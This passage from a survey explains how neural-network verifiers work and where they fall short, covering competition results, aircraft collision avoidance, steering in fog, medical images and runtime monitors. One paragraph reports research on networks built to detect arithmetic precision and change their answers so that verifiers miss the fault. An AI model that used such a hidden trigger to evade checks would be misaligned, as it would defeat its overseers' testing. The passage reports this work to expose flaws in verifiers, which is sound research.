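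The network also has to rule out fractional inputs such as 0.5. For each input *x*, the expression ReLU(*x*) − ReLU(2*x* − 1) is zero if *x* is 0 or 1 and positive in between. The puzzle has a solution exactly when some input makes every clause true while keeping all these expressions at zero. A fast method for verifying every ReLU network would therefore solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly, which nobody has found a way to do.

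The result is about the worst case, and many real questions are much easier. Even networks built from 3-SAT problems are often manageable when they are small. An annual competition for verifiers includes 100 such networks, with up to 100 true-or-false variables each, and in 2026 four tools solved them all.

### What the best tools can solve

That competition, VNN-COMP, has run since 2020. Each question, or instance, consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool gains 10 points for a correct answer and loses 150 for a wrong one, which discourages guessing. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports results for seven tools on 16 main sets of questions and nine additional ones. The networks ranged from about 100 weights to 138 million. Time limits typically ranged from 20 seconds to several minutes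 per question, and the organisers aimed to keep each set under six hours.

The winner was α,β-CROWN, from a team led by the University of Illinois. It combines adjustable linear bounds with branch and bound and evaluates thousands of parts in parallel on a graphics processor (GPU). It solved 2,575 of the 2,699 main questions, or 95%, while NeuralSAT solved 2,437 and PyRAT, a French tool, solved 2,092. But 1,080 of the main questions came from a single set about sentence classifiers with only about 4,000 weights. α,β-CROWN solved all of these and 92% of the rest.

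*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that 13 tools competed on 24 main sets in 2026. α,β-CROWN won again, solving 3,164 of 3,373 questions, or 94%. Vibecheck, a newcomer, came second with 3,108. Two researchers at Stony Brook University created it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool. The competing teams vote on which sets belong in the main group, and in 2026 it included several difficult sets that had been in the additional group the year before, so the winner's slightly lower share does not mean that verifiers got worse.

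The results for α,β-CROWN in 2026 varied widely between sets:

| Type of network | Weights | Average time limit | Questions | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 20 seconds | 1,080 | 100% |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 2 minutes | 186 | 100% |
| Image classifiers with a transformer design | 68,000 to 76,000 | 100 seconds | 200 | 61.5% |
| Image classifiers, 100 categories | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 100 seconds | 200 | 80% |
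| Image classifiers, 200 categories | 3.6 million | 100 seconds | 200 | 88.5% |
| VGG-16, a large image classifier | 138 million | 20 minutes | 18 | 100% |

The number of weights is a poor guide to difficulty. In some of the questions about VGG-16, only a single pixel could change, so most of the network's units were probably stable. Transformers are harder to verify than their size suggests because they contain operations that are more complicated than ReLUs and need rougher approximations. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer questions, while no other tool reported more than 123. The organisers of that set had removed nearly all the questions with known counterexamples, so it is not a good check on whether those proofs are correct.

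The percentages are also a poor guide to how many ordinary images a verifier could handle. For the transformers and the image classifiers with 100 or 200 categories, the people who chose the questions first removed any that simple linear bounds could prove.

A deliberately basic entry called SuperSimple shows how much branch and bound contributes. It searches for a counterexample with projected gradient descent, then tries linear bounds, and stops without branching if neither works. It found 1,007 counterexamples, 85% as many as α,β-CROWN, but only 544 proofs, 27% as many. Finding faults is therefore much easier than proving that there are none, and a team with limited expertise could find most of them with a simple tool but would need a much more elaborate one for proofs.

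### How much of a test set is provable

Certified accuracy is the useful measure for a complete test set. It is the share of images that the network classifies correctly and for which a verifier can prove that no permitted change alters the answer. Developers can raise it by training the network to have tight interval bounds as well as few errors. The 2026 competition included questions about six networks trained this way. For each network, Kaulen had run α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images, allowing up to 1,000 seconds per image.

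On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, one network was 83.5% accurate on unaltered images and had a certified accuracy of 66.0% when each colour value could shift by up to 2 steps out of 255. Kaulen trained a separate network for shifts of up to 8 steps, about 3% of the range. It was 57.2% accurate on unaltered images and had a certified accuracy of 35.5%. For one of the six networks, the verifier ran out of time on 14% of the images, so some of the uncertified answers may be robust.

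The most robust CIFAR-10 network in Bunzel's comparison kept 75.3% accuracy under attacks of about the same size, more than twice the certified figure. That number counts images on which the attacks failed, and a better attack might succeed on some of them. Developers who want proofs currently have to accept a large loss of accuracy even on small photographs, and a car maker would be unlikely to accept a pedestrian detector that was wrong on 43% of unaltered images.

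### Spreading the work over several GPUs

Verifying a large network also takes a lot of memory. A verifier has to store the weights and the tables that link each layer to the output. For a single layer of 262,144 units with 4,096 inputs, the weights alone take about 4 gigabytes, and α,β-CROWN normally keeps everything on one GPU.

Vorobyov and Ilyushin adapted two techniques that developers use to train large models on several GPUs. In one of them, tensor parallelism, each GPU stores part of every layer and does part of the calculation. With two GPUs, the peak memory on each fell from 26.8 to 13.5 gigabytes. However, the GPUs would have had to exchange a lot of data to calculate linear bounds for the inner layers, so Vorobyov and Ilyushin used interval bounds there instead. This made almost no difference in a shallow network, but the bounds were off by as much as 5.6 with four layers and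 792 with six. They were still correct, but much too loose to be useful.

The other technique, fully sharded data parallelism, divides only the storage. Each GPU stores half of the weights, fetches the rest of each layer's weights just before using them, and deletes them afterwards. The limits were bit for bit identical to those from a single GPU. Peak memory fell by only 34% to 39%, but this is the more promising approach for deep networks because the proofs lose no strength. Vorobyov and Ilyushin used it to complete a proof for one of the image classifiers with 100 categories.

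Once branch and bound begins, most of the memory goes to the adjustable slopes, because the verifier stores separate slopes for each unit in each part of the problem. Dividing the weights between GPUs does not reduce the memory these slopes need. Adding GPUs also cannot keep up with the exponential growth in the number of parts. Each additional unstable unit can double that number, so doubling the hardware might make up for only one more unit.

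### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing works on networks of any size and, unlike branch and bound, needs no access to their weights, but it leaves a small chance that the guarantee for a given image is wrong. It adds random noise to many copies of an image, runs the network on all of them, and takes the most common answer. If the network gives that answer for a share *p* of all possible noisy copies, the majority cannot change for any image within a distance of σΦ⁻¹(*p*), where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations. Testers cannot measure *p* exactly, so they estimate it from a sample, much as they would an error rate. Suppose that pixel values run from 0 to 1, σ is 0.25, and all 10,000 noisy copies of an image give the answer "pedestrian". With 99.9% confidence, *p* is then at least 99.93%, and the guaranteed distance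 is about 0.25 × 3.2 = 0.8. This is the total distance across all the pixels. If every value in a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels shifted by the same amount, each could move by only about half a step on a scale of 0 to 255. The guarantee also applies only to the majority vote, so a car would have to run its network thousands of times on every image to benefit from it.

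## What has been proved about aircraft, steering and medical-image networks

A verifier can prove a property of a network only if someone has specified that property exactly. Specifying it is easiest when the network approximates a table of known correct answers, and hardest when it interprets images.

### A table compressed into 45 networks

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Once a second, it advises a left or right turn, either weak (1.5 degrees a second) or strong (3 degrees a second), or reports "clear of conflict". Its designers calculated the best advice in advance for a grid of possible encounters, which produced a table of more than 2 gigabytes. Certified aircraft computers have little memory, so researchers trained 45 neural networks to reproduce the table in less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLUs and five inputs: the distance to the other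 aircraft, its direction, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The previous advice and the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation determine which network to use.

Engineers had already run 1.5 million simulated encounters, but a network could still give wrong advice between the simulated points. To look for such errors, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, wrote ten properties that the networks should have. One is that a network should never report "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead and flying towards the aircraft. The exact version applies when the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, within about 3.4 degrees of straight ahead, and flying in almost exactly the opposite direction. The aircraft must also be flying at 980 feet per second or more, and the intruder at 960 or more. Reluplex proved this property for all 42 networks to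 which it applied, in just under eight hours.

Altogether, Katz and colleagues checked 171 combinations of a property and a network. They proved 130, found counterexamples to 36 and ran out of time on five. All but one of the counterexamples concerned a single property, that "clear of conflict" should never get the worst score when the intruder is distant and slow. The researchers later judged these violations acceptable because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice, so the property was at fault. The remaining counterexample was a real disagreement between a network and the table, and they planned to correct it by retraining the network.

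Verifiers have since become much faster. One of the 2017 properties took about 110 hours to prove for 41 networks, whereas the winner of the 2026 competition solved every collision-avoidance question under time limits that averaged two minutes.

The head-on property shows that a proof about a single answer can establish very little about safety. At those speeds, the two aircraft meet in less than a second, and even a strong turn would move an aircraft only about 20 feet sideways in that time. To avoid a collision, the system has to give good advice much earlier and keep giving it.

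### Whole encounters

Proving that the aircraft stay apart requires closed-loop verification, which combines the networks with equations for how the aircraft move. In *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) used this method to prove simplified networks safe as long as the aircraft's movements stayed within set limits. When they relaxed those limits, they found potentially unsafe encounters.

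Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tried to prove the safety of the 45 original networks. They generously assumed perfect sensors, an aircraft that follows advice instantly, and an intruder that flies straight at a constant speed. They rounded positions, speeds and headings to a grid so they could run the networks on every possible input instead of calculating bounds. They worked backwards, one second at a time, from every near mid-air collision (aircraft within 500 feet of each other at the same altitude) to see whether a normal encounter could lead to it.

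Within about a minute, they found encounters that ended in a near collision. The original networks, without any rounding, also failed in these encounters. In one, the aircraft was already moving out of the path of a faster intruder when the system turned it back into that path.

Random simulation rarely finds these failures. Bak and Tran found an average of 17 near collisions per 1.5 million simulated encounters between aircraft at the same altitude. When the altitude difference was changing, the average was 0.07, or about one in 21 million encounters. They drew the encounters evenly from the whole operating range, so these rates do not estimate how often the networks would fail in real traffic.

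Bak and Tran proved safety for aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, which took 32 minutes and required checking 3.7 million cases. But the proof applies only to the version with rounded inputs. With the original networks, they found another near collision at 964 feet per second.

The vertical version of the system, which advises aircraft to climb or descend, has similar problems. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) reports unsafe behaviour in level flight after six kinds of previous advice. All of these networks are research prototypes, not the system installed in aircraft.

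### Storing the network's mistakes

Because the table gives the right answer at every grid point, engineers can also check a network against the whole table and store corrections for its errors. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, did this at the German Aerospace Center for simplified horizontal and vertical systems. Their networks matched the table at 99.65% of the horizontal points and 97.77% of the vertical ones. The researchers stored the correct advice for the remaining points in a second table, which the system checks before using the network. The combination is therefore right at all 2.15 million horizontal and 36.5 million vertical points, regardless of the network's accuracy.

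The guarantee covers only the points themselves. In flight, the system rounds each situation to the nearest point, and nobody has proved that the advice for that point is safe for the actual situation. An earlier design from 2021, which Christensen and colleagues describe, covered the gaps by dividing the inputs into 304,000 boxes. A verifier tried to prove that the network's advice was consistent with the table throughout each box, and the designers stored the table's advice wherever the proof failed. However, they fixed the speeds of both aircraft and considered only encounters without vertical separation.

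The new horizontal system takes up 4.76 mebibytes and the vertical one 222.83, compared with at least 4,096 for the real system's table. This comparison overstates the memory saved because the simplified systems have far fewer points. A list of the best advice at each of those points, at one byte per point, would need only about 2 mebibytes for the horizontal system and 35 for the vertical one, less than the networks with their corrections. The method may save memory at full scale, where a single part of the horizontal system could have 1.2 billion points, but Christensen and colleagues have not yet tested it there.

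### How long a bearing will last

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace studied a network that estimates how much longer a mechanical bearing in an aircraft will last. EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA* describes the joint project, which ended in 2023. No table gives the right answers for a network that predicts wear. Ground staff use the estimate to plan maintenance, so a mistake is less immediately dangerous than one in collision avoidance.

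The engineers turned two reasonable expectations into exact properties. Stability means that a small change in the measurements must not change the estimate much. If *f*(*x*) is the estimate for measurements *x*, then |*f*(*x*′) − *f*(*x*)| must stay below a set limit for every *x*′ close to *x*. Monotonicity means that the estimate must not rise when the measurements show more wear, so *f*(*x*′) ≤ *f*(*x*) whenever *x*′ indicates a more worn bearing than *x*.

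Engineers can check both properties without knowing the bearing's true remaining life, so a useless network could satisfy them. A network that always output "500 hours" would be stable and would never raise its estimate as wear increased. A third kind of property helps rule out such networks by requiring the estimate to fall within an expected range for certain measurements.

The proofs also cover only part of the possible inputs. In *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment*, Kirov, Rollini and colleagues (2024) wanted the properties to hold for all inputs, but checked them only around the points of the test set to make verification practical. They left the question of how well those neighbourhoods represent the other inputs for later work.

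Kirov and Rollini (2024), in *Benchmark*, published the bearing problem for other researchers, and it became part of the annual verification competition. According to Ladner and colleagues, the questions cover three networks. The stability questions allow 2 to 16 of the inputs to change by between 5% and 40%, and the monotonicity questions use shifts of 5% to 20%. Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026), in *NNV3*, ran their verifier on 62 of the competition's questions. It proved the property in 10, found counterexamples in 47 and could not decide the other 5. An estimate may be right to change when a measurement changes by 40%, so a counterexample is not necessarily a fault. Someone who knows bearings has to decide how much change is acceptable before the results are of much use in judging the network.

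EASA concluded that the tools need to handle larger problems. In *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), Darren Cofer of Collins judged that only networks with a few numerical inputs, each with a known range, were ready for highly critical aircraft functions. This excludes networks that process images. He also reported a check of a Boeing collision-avoidance network. The check confirmed that the network's aircraft always turned away from another flying in the same direction within 2,750 metres, but found that it did not turn away from an oncoming aircraft at the minimum distance.

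### Limiting the error everywhere

Collins has since developed a method that covers the whole input space of small networks. *Ensuring Machine Learning Generalization in Avionics Using Formal Methods* (Clavière, 2025) describes dividing the possible inputs into regions and proving that the network's error stays below a set threshold in each region.

Suppose engineers know that the correct value lies between 100 and 104 throughout one region, and a verifier proves that the network's output there lies between 99 and 105. The error is then at most 5. If the threshold is 6, that region needs no further work. If it is 3, the engineers split the region into smaller ones, where both ranges are usually narrower, and obtain new data where they need it.

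Clavière reports that the method worked for one avionics function. Unlike a test set, it covers the inputs between the checked points. It also limits how wrong the network's answer can be, which proving stability does not do. But it requires knowing the correct answer across each region, which is realistic for a network that approximates a known calculation but not for one that detects pedestrians. The number of regions also grows too quickly for the method to handle a network with many inputs.

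### Steering in fog, at night and in low sun

The correct output of a network that steers from camera images depends on where the car is in its lane. In *Testing Between the Test Cases*, Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026) therefore used the lane's width to set how much steering error to tolerate. They worked entirely in a driving simulator, on a highway and on an arterial, a main urban road with tighter corners. The networks controlled only the steering, while the car travelled at a constant 20 miles an hour.

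Two networks were trained for each road, one only in clear conditions and the other also in fog, at night and in low sun. The highway networks had 5,152 and 15,456 ReLUs, and the arterial networks had 50,944 and 101,888.

To describe fog to the verifier, they rendered two images from exactly the same position, one clear and one foggy, and mixed them:

*x*(*s*) = *x*(clear) + *s* × (*x*(fog) − *x*(clear))

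The fog strength *s* runs from 0 (the clear image) to 1 (full fog). The verifier had to consider only this number, rather than the thousands of pixel values in the images. It divided the range of *s* into 16 parts and computed linear bounds on the steering in each part. It handled night and low sun the same way.

The tolerance comes from the widths of the car and the lane. The lane is 3.5 metres wide and the car 2.164, which leaves 0.668 metres, or 2.19 feet, on each side. A constant steering error of Δ radians moves a car sideways by about *v*²*T*²Δ / 2*L*, where *v* is the speed, *T* is how long the error lasts and *L* is the distance between the axles. If the error lasts 1.85 seconds, about 0.84 degrees is enough to move the car to the edge of the lane.

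Ghalan and colleagues certified a network if its average steering error over the lap stayed within this tolerance. They measured the error at 133 places on the arterial by comparing the network's steering with its own steering in clear conditions, and they let *s* vary from place to place.

On the highway, the verifier's verdict matched the driving test in all six cases that involved fog, night or low sun. The arterial results were less clear:

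| Training | Condition | Result when driven | Certified? | Largest average error, as a multiple of the tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear only | Fog | left the lane | no | 1.01 at strength 0.41 |
| Clear only | Low sun | left the lane | no | 1.87 at strength 0.60 |
| Clear only | Night | left the lane | no | up to about 13 |
| All four | Fog | drifted up to 1.95 feet | no | 1.18, if the strength varies along the road |
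| All four | Night | drifted up to 1.00 foot | no | 1.21, if the strength varies along the road |
| All four | Low sun | drifted up to 2.19 feet | yes | within tolerance |

### What the intermediate strengths revealed

The top row shows that the network did worse in partial fog than in full fog. At full strength, the average error was 0.69 of the tolerance, so a bound calculated at that strength alone would have certified the network. At a strength of 0.41, the error was 1.01 and the network failed. In low sun, the same network's error was 0.37 at full strength and 1.87 at a strength of 0.60.

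This is a good argument for checking the whole range of strengths, because trusting a bound at full strength would have been a mistake. But the proof did not find a failure that driving had missed, since the network had left the lane on every lap it drove in either condition. Ghalan and colleagues have not yet driven the network at the intermediate strengths.

The explanation for the failures is also incomplete. The car left the lane in full fog and in full low sun, even though the calculated error in both conditions was well within the tolerance. An excessive error at an intermediate strength cannot have caused that, so the lap average must leave something out.

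One possible reason is that errors in a few places have little effect on an average over a whole lap. If a network steered perfectly at 123 of the 133 places and had five times the permitted error at the other 10, its average error would be only 0.38 of the tolerance, so it would pass even though the car would leave its lane. Errors to the left and right can also cancel out. Ghalan and colleagues first tried using the error on the single worst image, but that rejected networks that drove well. An average over a few seconds of driving would be closer to what the tolerance describes.

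The calculated ratio also depends on *T*, in proportion to its square. The researchers chose 1.85 seconds based on when cars began to leave the highway lane, so the highway verdicts are not fully independent of the driving tests. Those verdicts do hold over a wide range of values of *T*, and the researchers used the same value on the arterial without adjusting it. But the fog result of 1.01 is so close to the limit that reducing *T* by a hundredth of a second would lower it to about 1.00. The low-sun result of 1.87 is much more secure.

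### Two refusals and a narrow pass

On the arterial road, the verifier could not certify the network trained in all four conditions for fog or for night, although the network kept the car in its lane in both. Its average error stayed within the tolerance at every fixed strength of fog or darkness. The average error exceeded the tolerance only when the strength varied from place to place so that the errors all pushed the car in the same direction. The researchers found actual patterns of this kind, so the failures to certify were not due to loose bounds.

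Whether such a pattern matters depends on whether it could occur on a real road. Fog does come in patches, but they are unlikely to have the exact densities and positions the pattern requires. Darkness seems even less likely to vary in this way. Limiting how quickly the strength of the fog or darkness can change along the road would be more realistic, but the verifier could then no longer find the worst case for each place separately.

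The same network received a certificate for low sun even though it drifted by 2.19 feet, the whole available margin. The certificate covers only the change from the network's steering in clear conditions, where it already drifted by up to 1.30 feet. Good performance was also hard to reproduce. Ghalan and colleagues trained 16 more networks for the arterial in all four conditions, and none passed a stricter driving test.

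Another limitation is that a mix of a clear image and a very foggy one does not look exactly like light fog, because real fog hides distant objects more than near ones. The researchers had tried a standard formula for fog, but it affected the networks much more than the simulator's fog did. They left out rain because the simulator renders it partly at random.

The study's main achievement is to represent fog by a single number, its strength. Most verification of image networks lets every pixel vary separately, which includes many images that no camera would produce. Varying only the strength of the fog is much closer to something a driver would recognise, and it keeps the set of images small enough to verify a network with 101,888 ReLUs in minutes.

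### Medical images

Networks for medical images are often much larger. The hardest to verify are segmentation networks, which label every pixel, for example to outline the lungs on an X-ray. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) notes that formal methods can verify such networks on toy datasets, but that for large networks and detailed images they either fail to scale or give meaningless bounds. The leading verification competitions include only segmentation networks with fewer than a million weights. *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (2025) also found that exact methods do not scale to segmentation.

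For networks that segment lung X-rays, Tumlin and colleagues therefore replace proof with a statistical guarantee. Their tool trains a simpler model to imitate the network, runs both on a random sample of altered images, and measures how far apart their outputs are. It then widens the simpler model's range of outputs to allow for the difference. With 99.9% confidence, the network's output will fall within that range for at least 99.9% of images altered in the same random way. The guarantee covers the whole output at once, which is important because a 512-by-512 X-ray has a label for each of its 262,144 pixels, and separate 99.9% guarantees for each label could still leave about 262 wrong.

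Tumlin and colleagues demonstrated the method on a small object detector, checking three properties with 9,230 samples and about two minutes each. Ordinary testing would need the same number of samples to show with 99.9% confidence that an error rate is below 1 in 1,000 if one error occurs, so the guarantee is closer to a very thorough test than to a proof. It does not establish how the detector handles the worst possible change, which random samples are likely to miss.

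The same tool can produce proofs for video and three-dimensional scans, but the demonstration used four-frame clips of handwritten digits. The tool proved the network robust on 7 of 10 clips when each pixel could shift by up to 3 steps out of 255, and could not determine whether it was robust on the other three.

Pixel shifts this small are little like the differences between hospitals. A different scanner can change contrast and sharpness across the whole image, and a different technician may put the marker in another corner. Proving robustness to small shifts also would not have exposed the shortcuts in the chest X-ray networks. A chest drain remains visible when every pixel changes slightly, so a network that relies on the drain could be provably stable and still miss a collapsed lung in a patient without a drain.

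Mixing two images, as in the steering study, might come closer to clinical variation, but it would require images of the same patient in the same position from two scanners, which hospitals rarely have. Ghalan and colleagues rejected a collection of paired road photographs for a similar reason, because the two drives had slightly different viewpoints. Changes in brightness and contrast are easier because a formula can produce them from a single image. Ghalan and colleagues cite earlier work that verified networks against both. No such formula exists for the differences between hospitals' patients.

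## What a proof leaves open, and how tests and monitors fill it

Every proof about a neural network depends on a set of inputs, a property the outputs must have, and a mathematical model of the network's calculation, all of which people supply. If any of these does not match the real system, a car that uses the network can still hit someone even though the proof is correct.

### Nobody can write an exact definition of "pedestrian"

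To prove that a network detects every pedestrian, engineers would need a formula that picks out every image that contains a pedestrian. Geng, Le and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, conclude that specifying the inputs by hand is no easier than programming the task directly. The same applies to detecting tumours, which even experienced radiologists sometimes miss.

Some researchers replace the missing formula with something a computer can evaluate. *CAMUS* (2019), a proposal for verifying perception networks, makes a simulator part of the proof. Engineers choose where the simulator draws a pedestrian, so they know the right answer for every image and can try to prove that the car avoids every pedestrian the simulator can draw. *Generate and Verify* (2020) instead uses a generative model, a network that turns a few physical quantities into an image, and notes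 that this makes the guarantee partly statistical. In *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (2019), Cheng, Huang and colleagues trained an extra component on the later layers of a perception network from Audi to recognise the relevant property of the input.

*Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) trains a second network to recognise stop signs, alongside the one that drives the car. Engineers can then try to prove a statement such as "whenever the second network recognises a stop sign, the driving network slows the car". The two networks need different training data, because a sign that both miss does not violate the statement. Even then, they may share errors.

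All these proofs are about the simulator's pedestrians or the second network's stop signs, so engineers still need tests on real images to find out how well these match real pedestrians and stop signs.

### A stable answer can be wrong

Local robustness only requires the network's answer to stay the same near a chosen image, so it needs no definition of a pedestrian. But if the network misses a woman under an umbrella, a verifier may be able to prove that it also misses her in every slightly altered copy of the image. *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026), which studies networks that estimate angles, therefore reports separately how many of the provably stable answers are also correct, meaning within 10 degrees of the true angle.

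The proofs also cover only images close to the chosen ones. Geng and colleagues found that, for handwritten digits, the regions a verifier could certify around the training images contained none of the test images. A certified region has to stop before the nearest misclassified image, and a new handwritten digit usually differs from the training images by more than that distance.

They had more success with activation patterns. For each digit, they listed the ReLUs that were active, or inactive, for nearly all training images of that digit. They then used the verifier Marabou to prove that the network gives the same answer for every input with that pattern, however far the input is from a training image. These patterns covered up to 84% of the test images. An image can still match one digit's pattern and be labeled as another, as happened with a test image labeled 7 that matched the verified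 pattern for 1.

Certified accuracy, the share of test images with a correct and provably stable answer, has the same statistical limits as any other test score. The 66.0% that Kaulen measured on 10,000 small photographs has a margin of error of about 0.9 points, and the score could be much lower with a different camera. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) found that certified robustness varies more than accuracy when developers retrain a network from different random starting points. Networks that were better than average on one test set were not always better on a second.

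### Images that no camera takes

Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, note that the inputs a network will receive in use usually have no precise mathematical description. A proof therefore covers a substitute set, which can include inputs that never occur. For example, a yes-or-no switch may enter the network as 0 or 1, but verifiers often check the whole range in between because checking the two cases separately takes longer. They can then return a counterexample with the switch at 0.97, which is impossible in practice.

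The set of inputs a proof covers can also be far too small. Ladner and colleagues describe one group of verification questions about a camera that moves by as little as a hundredth of a millimetre. A car travelling at 54 kilometres an hour and taking ten images a second moves 1.5 metres between images, which is 150,000 times that distance. Even this tiny set contains impossible images, because it allows each pixel any value between its lowest and highest during the movement. One image can therefore combine pixels from different camera positions.

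An unnecessarily large input set is mainly a nuisance, because it makes proofs harder and produces irrelevant counterexamples. Leaving out real inputs is more dangerous, because the proof succeeds without showing that they are missing.

### When the computer rounds differently

Most verifiers analyse a network as if it calculated with exact real numbers, but computers round. In 32-bit arithmetic, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0, because the format has no room for the added 1. In 64-bit arithmetic, it gives 1. The order of operations also matters, since 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 gives 1 in both formats. Graphics processors divide long sums between many parallel units, and the order of addition can change from one run to the next.

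Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, used this to hide faults from verifiers. They added units to a digit-recognition network that detected the precision of the arithmetic and changed the answers accordingly. One version was 98.11% accurate in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit. Other versions changed their answers depending on the order of addition. All ten set-ups of well-known verifiers that they tested missed both the precision-dependent fault and the hardest of the order-dependent ones.

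Those networks were built to deceive, but *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) also reports false certificates for three ordinary image networks, from a certifier that was itself formally verified and calculated exactly. The false certificates appeared only for input changes between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶ in size. At the sizes researchers normally use, from 0.141 to 0.3, Murray's search found none for any test image.

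Murray then added a million to every unit in one layer of the digit network and subtracted the effect in the next. With exact arithmetic the two steps almost cancel, but in practice they leave large rounding errors. Accuracy hardly changed, yet at least 24 of the 9,549 certificates at the usual size were now false. To fix this, he calculates a limit on the rounding error and requires each answer to have that much extra margin. He checked the theory by computer, but the program that applies it is not verified.

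Developers often replace a network's weights with 8-bit integers so it runs faster on a small chip. Cordeiro and colleagues explain that integer sums give the same result in any order, which removes one source of uncertainty. However, the integer network computes a different function from the original, so it needs its own proof.

### Mistakes in the verifiers themselves

Verifiers are complicated programs, and they contain ordinary bugs. For *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained 26 small networks with 206 hidden counterexamples that strong attacks could not find. Three leading verifiers, α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and a 2023 version of Marabou, reported proofs of some properties that these counterexamples disprove. The first two shared a bug because they used the same software library, which wrongly treated two settings of a pooling layer as always equal, so comparing their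 answers would not have exposed the mistake. The library's developers have since corrected it.

In the 2026 competition, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked the required counterexample, according to Ladner and colleagues. The winner, α,β-CROWN, gave one such answer, and NeuralSAT gave 94. There could be more false proofs than those recorded, because the organisers usually discover one only when another tool finds a valid counterexample.

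According to *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025), verifying a mature verifier directly would be close to infeasible. Instead, the verifier can write out a proof certificate, a record of its reasoning that a much simpler program can check. For the two-ReLU network from earlier, the certificate would prove that the output *y* can never exceed 2.5. When both ReLUs are active, *y* equals 2*x*₁, so a counterexample would need 2*x*₁ to be more than 2.5. But *x*₁ is at most 1, so 2*x*₁ is at most 2. For this case, the certificate only has to record the multiplier, 2. The checker multiplies the limit on *x*₁ by 2, confirms the contradiction and goes on to the next case.

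*PICID* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) describes a verifier that writes such certificates in a standard format, and an independent program checks them with exact arithmetic. More than 99% of the certificates passed. The verifier gave a wrong answer to one question, and its certificate identified the steps that could have caused the error. The method currently handles only ReLU networks, and the largest in the tests had about 1,000 units. The certificates also leave out the simplifications the verifier makes before it starts.

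Certificates can be extremely large. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025), by the same team, made them 37% to 82% smaller by removing unnecessary steps, which added 7% to 20% to verification time. A certificate of this kind concerns the network in exact arithmetic, so it protects against bugs in the verifier but not against rounding errors when the network runs in the car.

### From the network to the car

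Suppose engineers have proved that a network's braking command is at least 0.8 whenever an obstacle is less than 20 metres away. To conclude that the car will stop in time, they also need to know how fast it is going and how well it brakes. If *v* is the speed, *t* the delay before the brakes act and *a* the deceleration, the stopping distance is

*d* = *vt* + *v*² / 2*a*

At 15 metres a second (54 kilometres an hour), with a delay of 0.3 seconds and a deceleration of 6 metres per second squared, the car needs 4.5 + 18.75 = 23.25 metres to stop. If the network triggers braking only when the obstacle is 20 metres away, the car hits it at about 22 kilometres an hour, even though the proved property holds.

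Cordeiro and colleagues divide the full safety argument into three steps. Engineers prove a property of the network, show what it means for the physical quantities its inputs and outputs represent, and then show that the rest of the system behaves safely as a result. Most verifiers check only the network. Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues, in *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models*, add that a system is safe only if all its components and their interactions are safe. For a diagnosis, those interactions include how a doctor responds to the network's answer.

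### What the sceptics doubt

Sceptics argue that no proof can support a strong claim about the physical world, such as "this car will not hit a pedestrian". Suppose the engineers correct the rule so that the car brakes 23.25 metres from the obstacle. On a wet road that halves the deceleration, the car needs 42 metres to stop, and it hits the obstacle at about 38 kilometres an hour. The crash doesn't disprove the theorem, because the theorem's assumption about grip was false. Engineers can only measure grip, brake wear and sensor errors, not prove what they will be, and no list of assumptions includes everything that might happen on a street.

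*Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a US National Science Foundation workshop, agrees that worst-case guarantees depend on assumptions about the environment. It adds that engineers who allow for too many worst cases may produce an overcautious system, which could be less safe. In a related argument about security, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) warn in *Position* that calling robustness "guaranteed" creates a risk of its own by leading users to expect more than the certificates deliver.

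Defenders of verification can reply that conventional software has the same limitation. The code for a landing-gear warning is useless if the altimeter is wrong, but checking the code is still worthwhile. A proof that the braking command is correct for every speed and distance in a stated range removes a class of failures, so after an accident investigators could concentrate on the sensors, the brakes and the road. Proof attempts also find faults that random testing rarely finds, as Bak and Tran showed with aircraft collision avoidance.

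The sceptics are right to reject the strong claim, but their argument doesn't count against the narrow one as long as the developer states the assumptions and a monitor checks them while the car is driving.

### A simple controller that takes over

A runtime monitor is a separate component that watches a system in use and triggers a safe response when a condition is violated. In one common arrangement, a neural network normally drives a car, and a simple controller that engineers can verify takes over when the monitor detects a violation. The simple controller might only brake fully in a straight line.

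The monitor must switch to the simple controller while that controller can still stop the car. Switching when the obstacle is exactly one stopping distance away is too late, because the car keeps moving between checks. The monitor adds a margin for the distance the car can travel and the speed it can gain before the next check, and for the error of the distance sensor. Suppose the monitor checks ten times a second, the car can speed up by at most 0.3 metres per second between checks, and the sensor is accurate to within a metre. At 54 kilometres an hour, the simple controller must take over when the obstacle is about 27 metres away.

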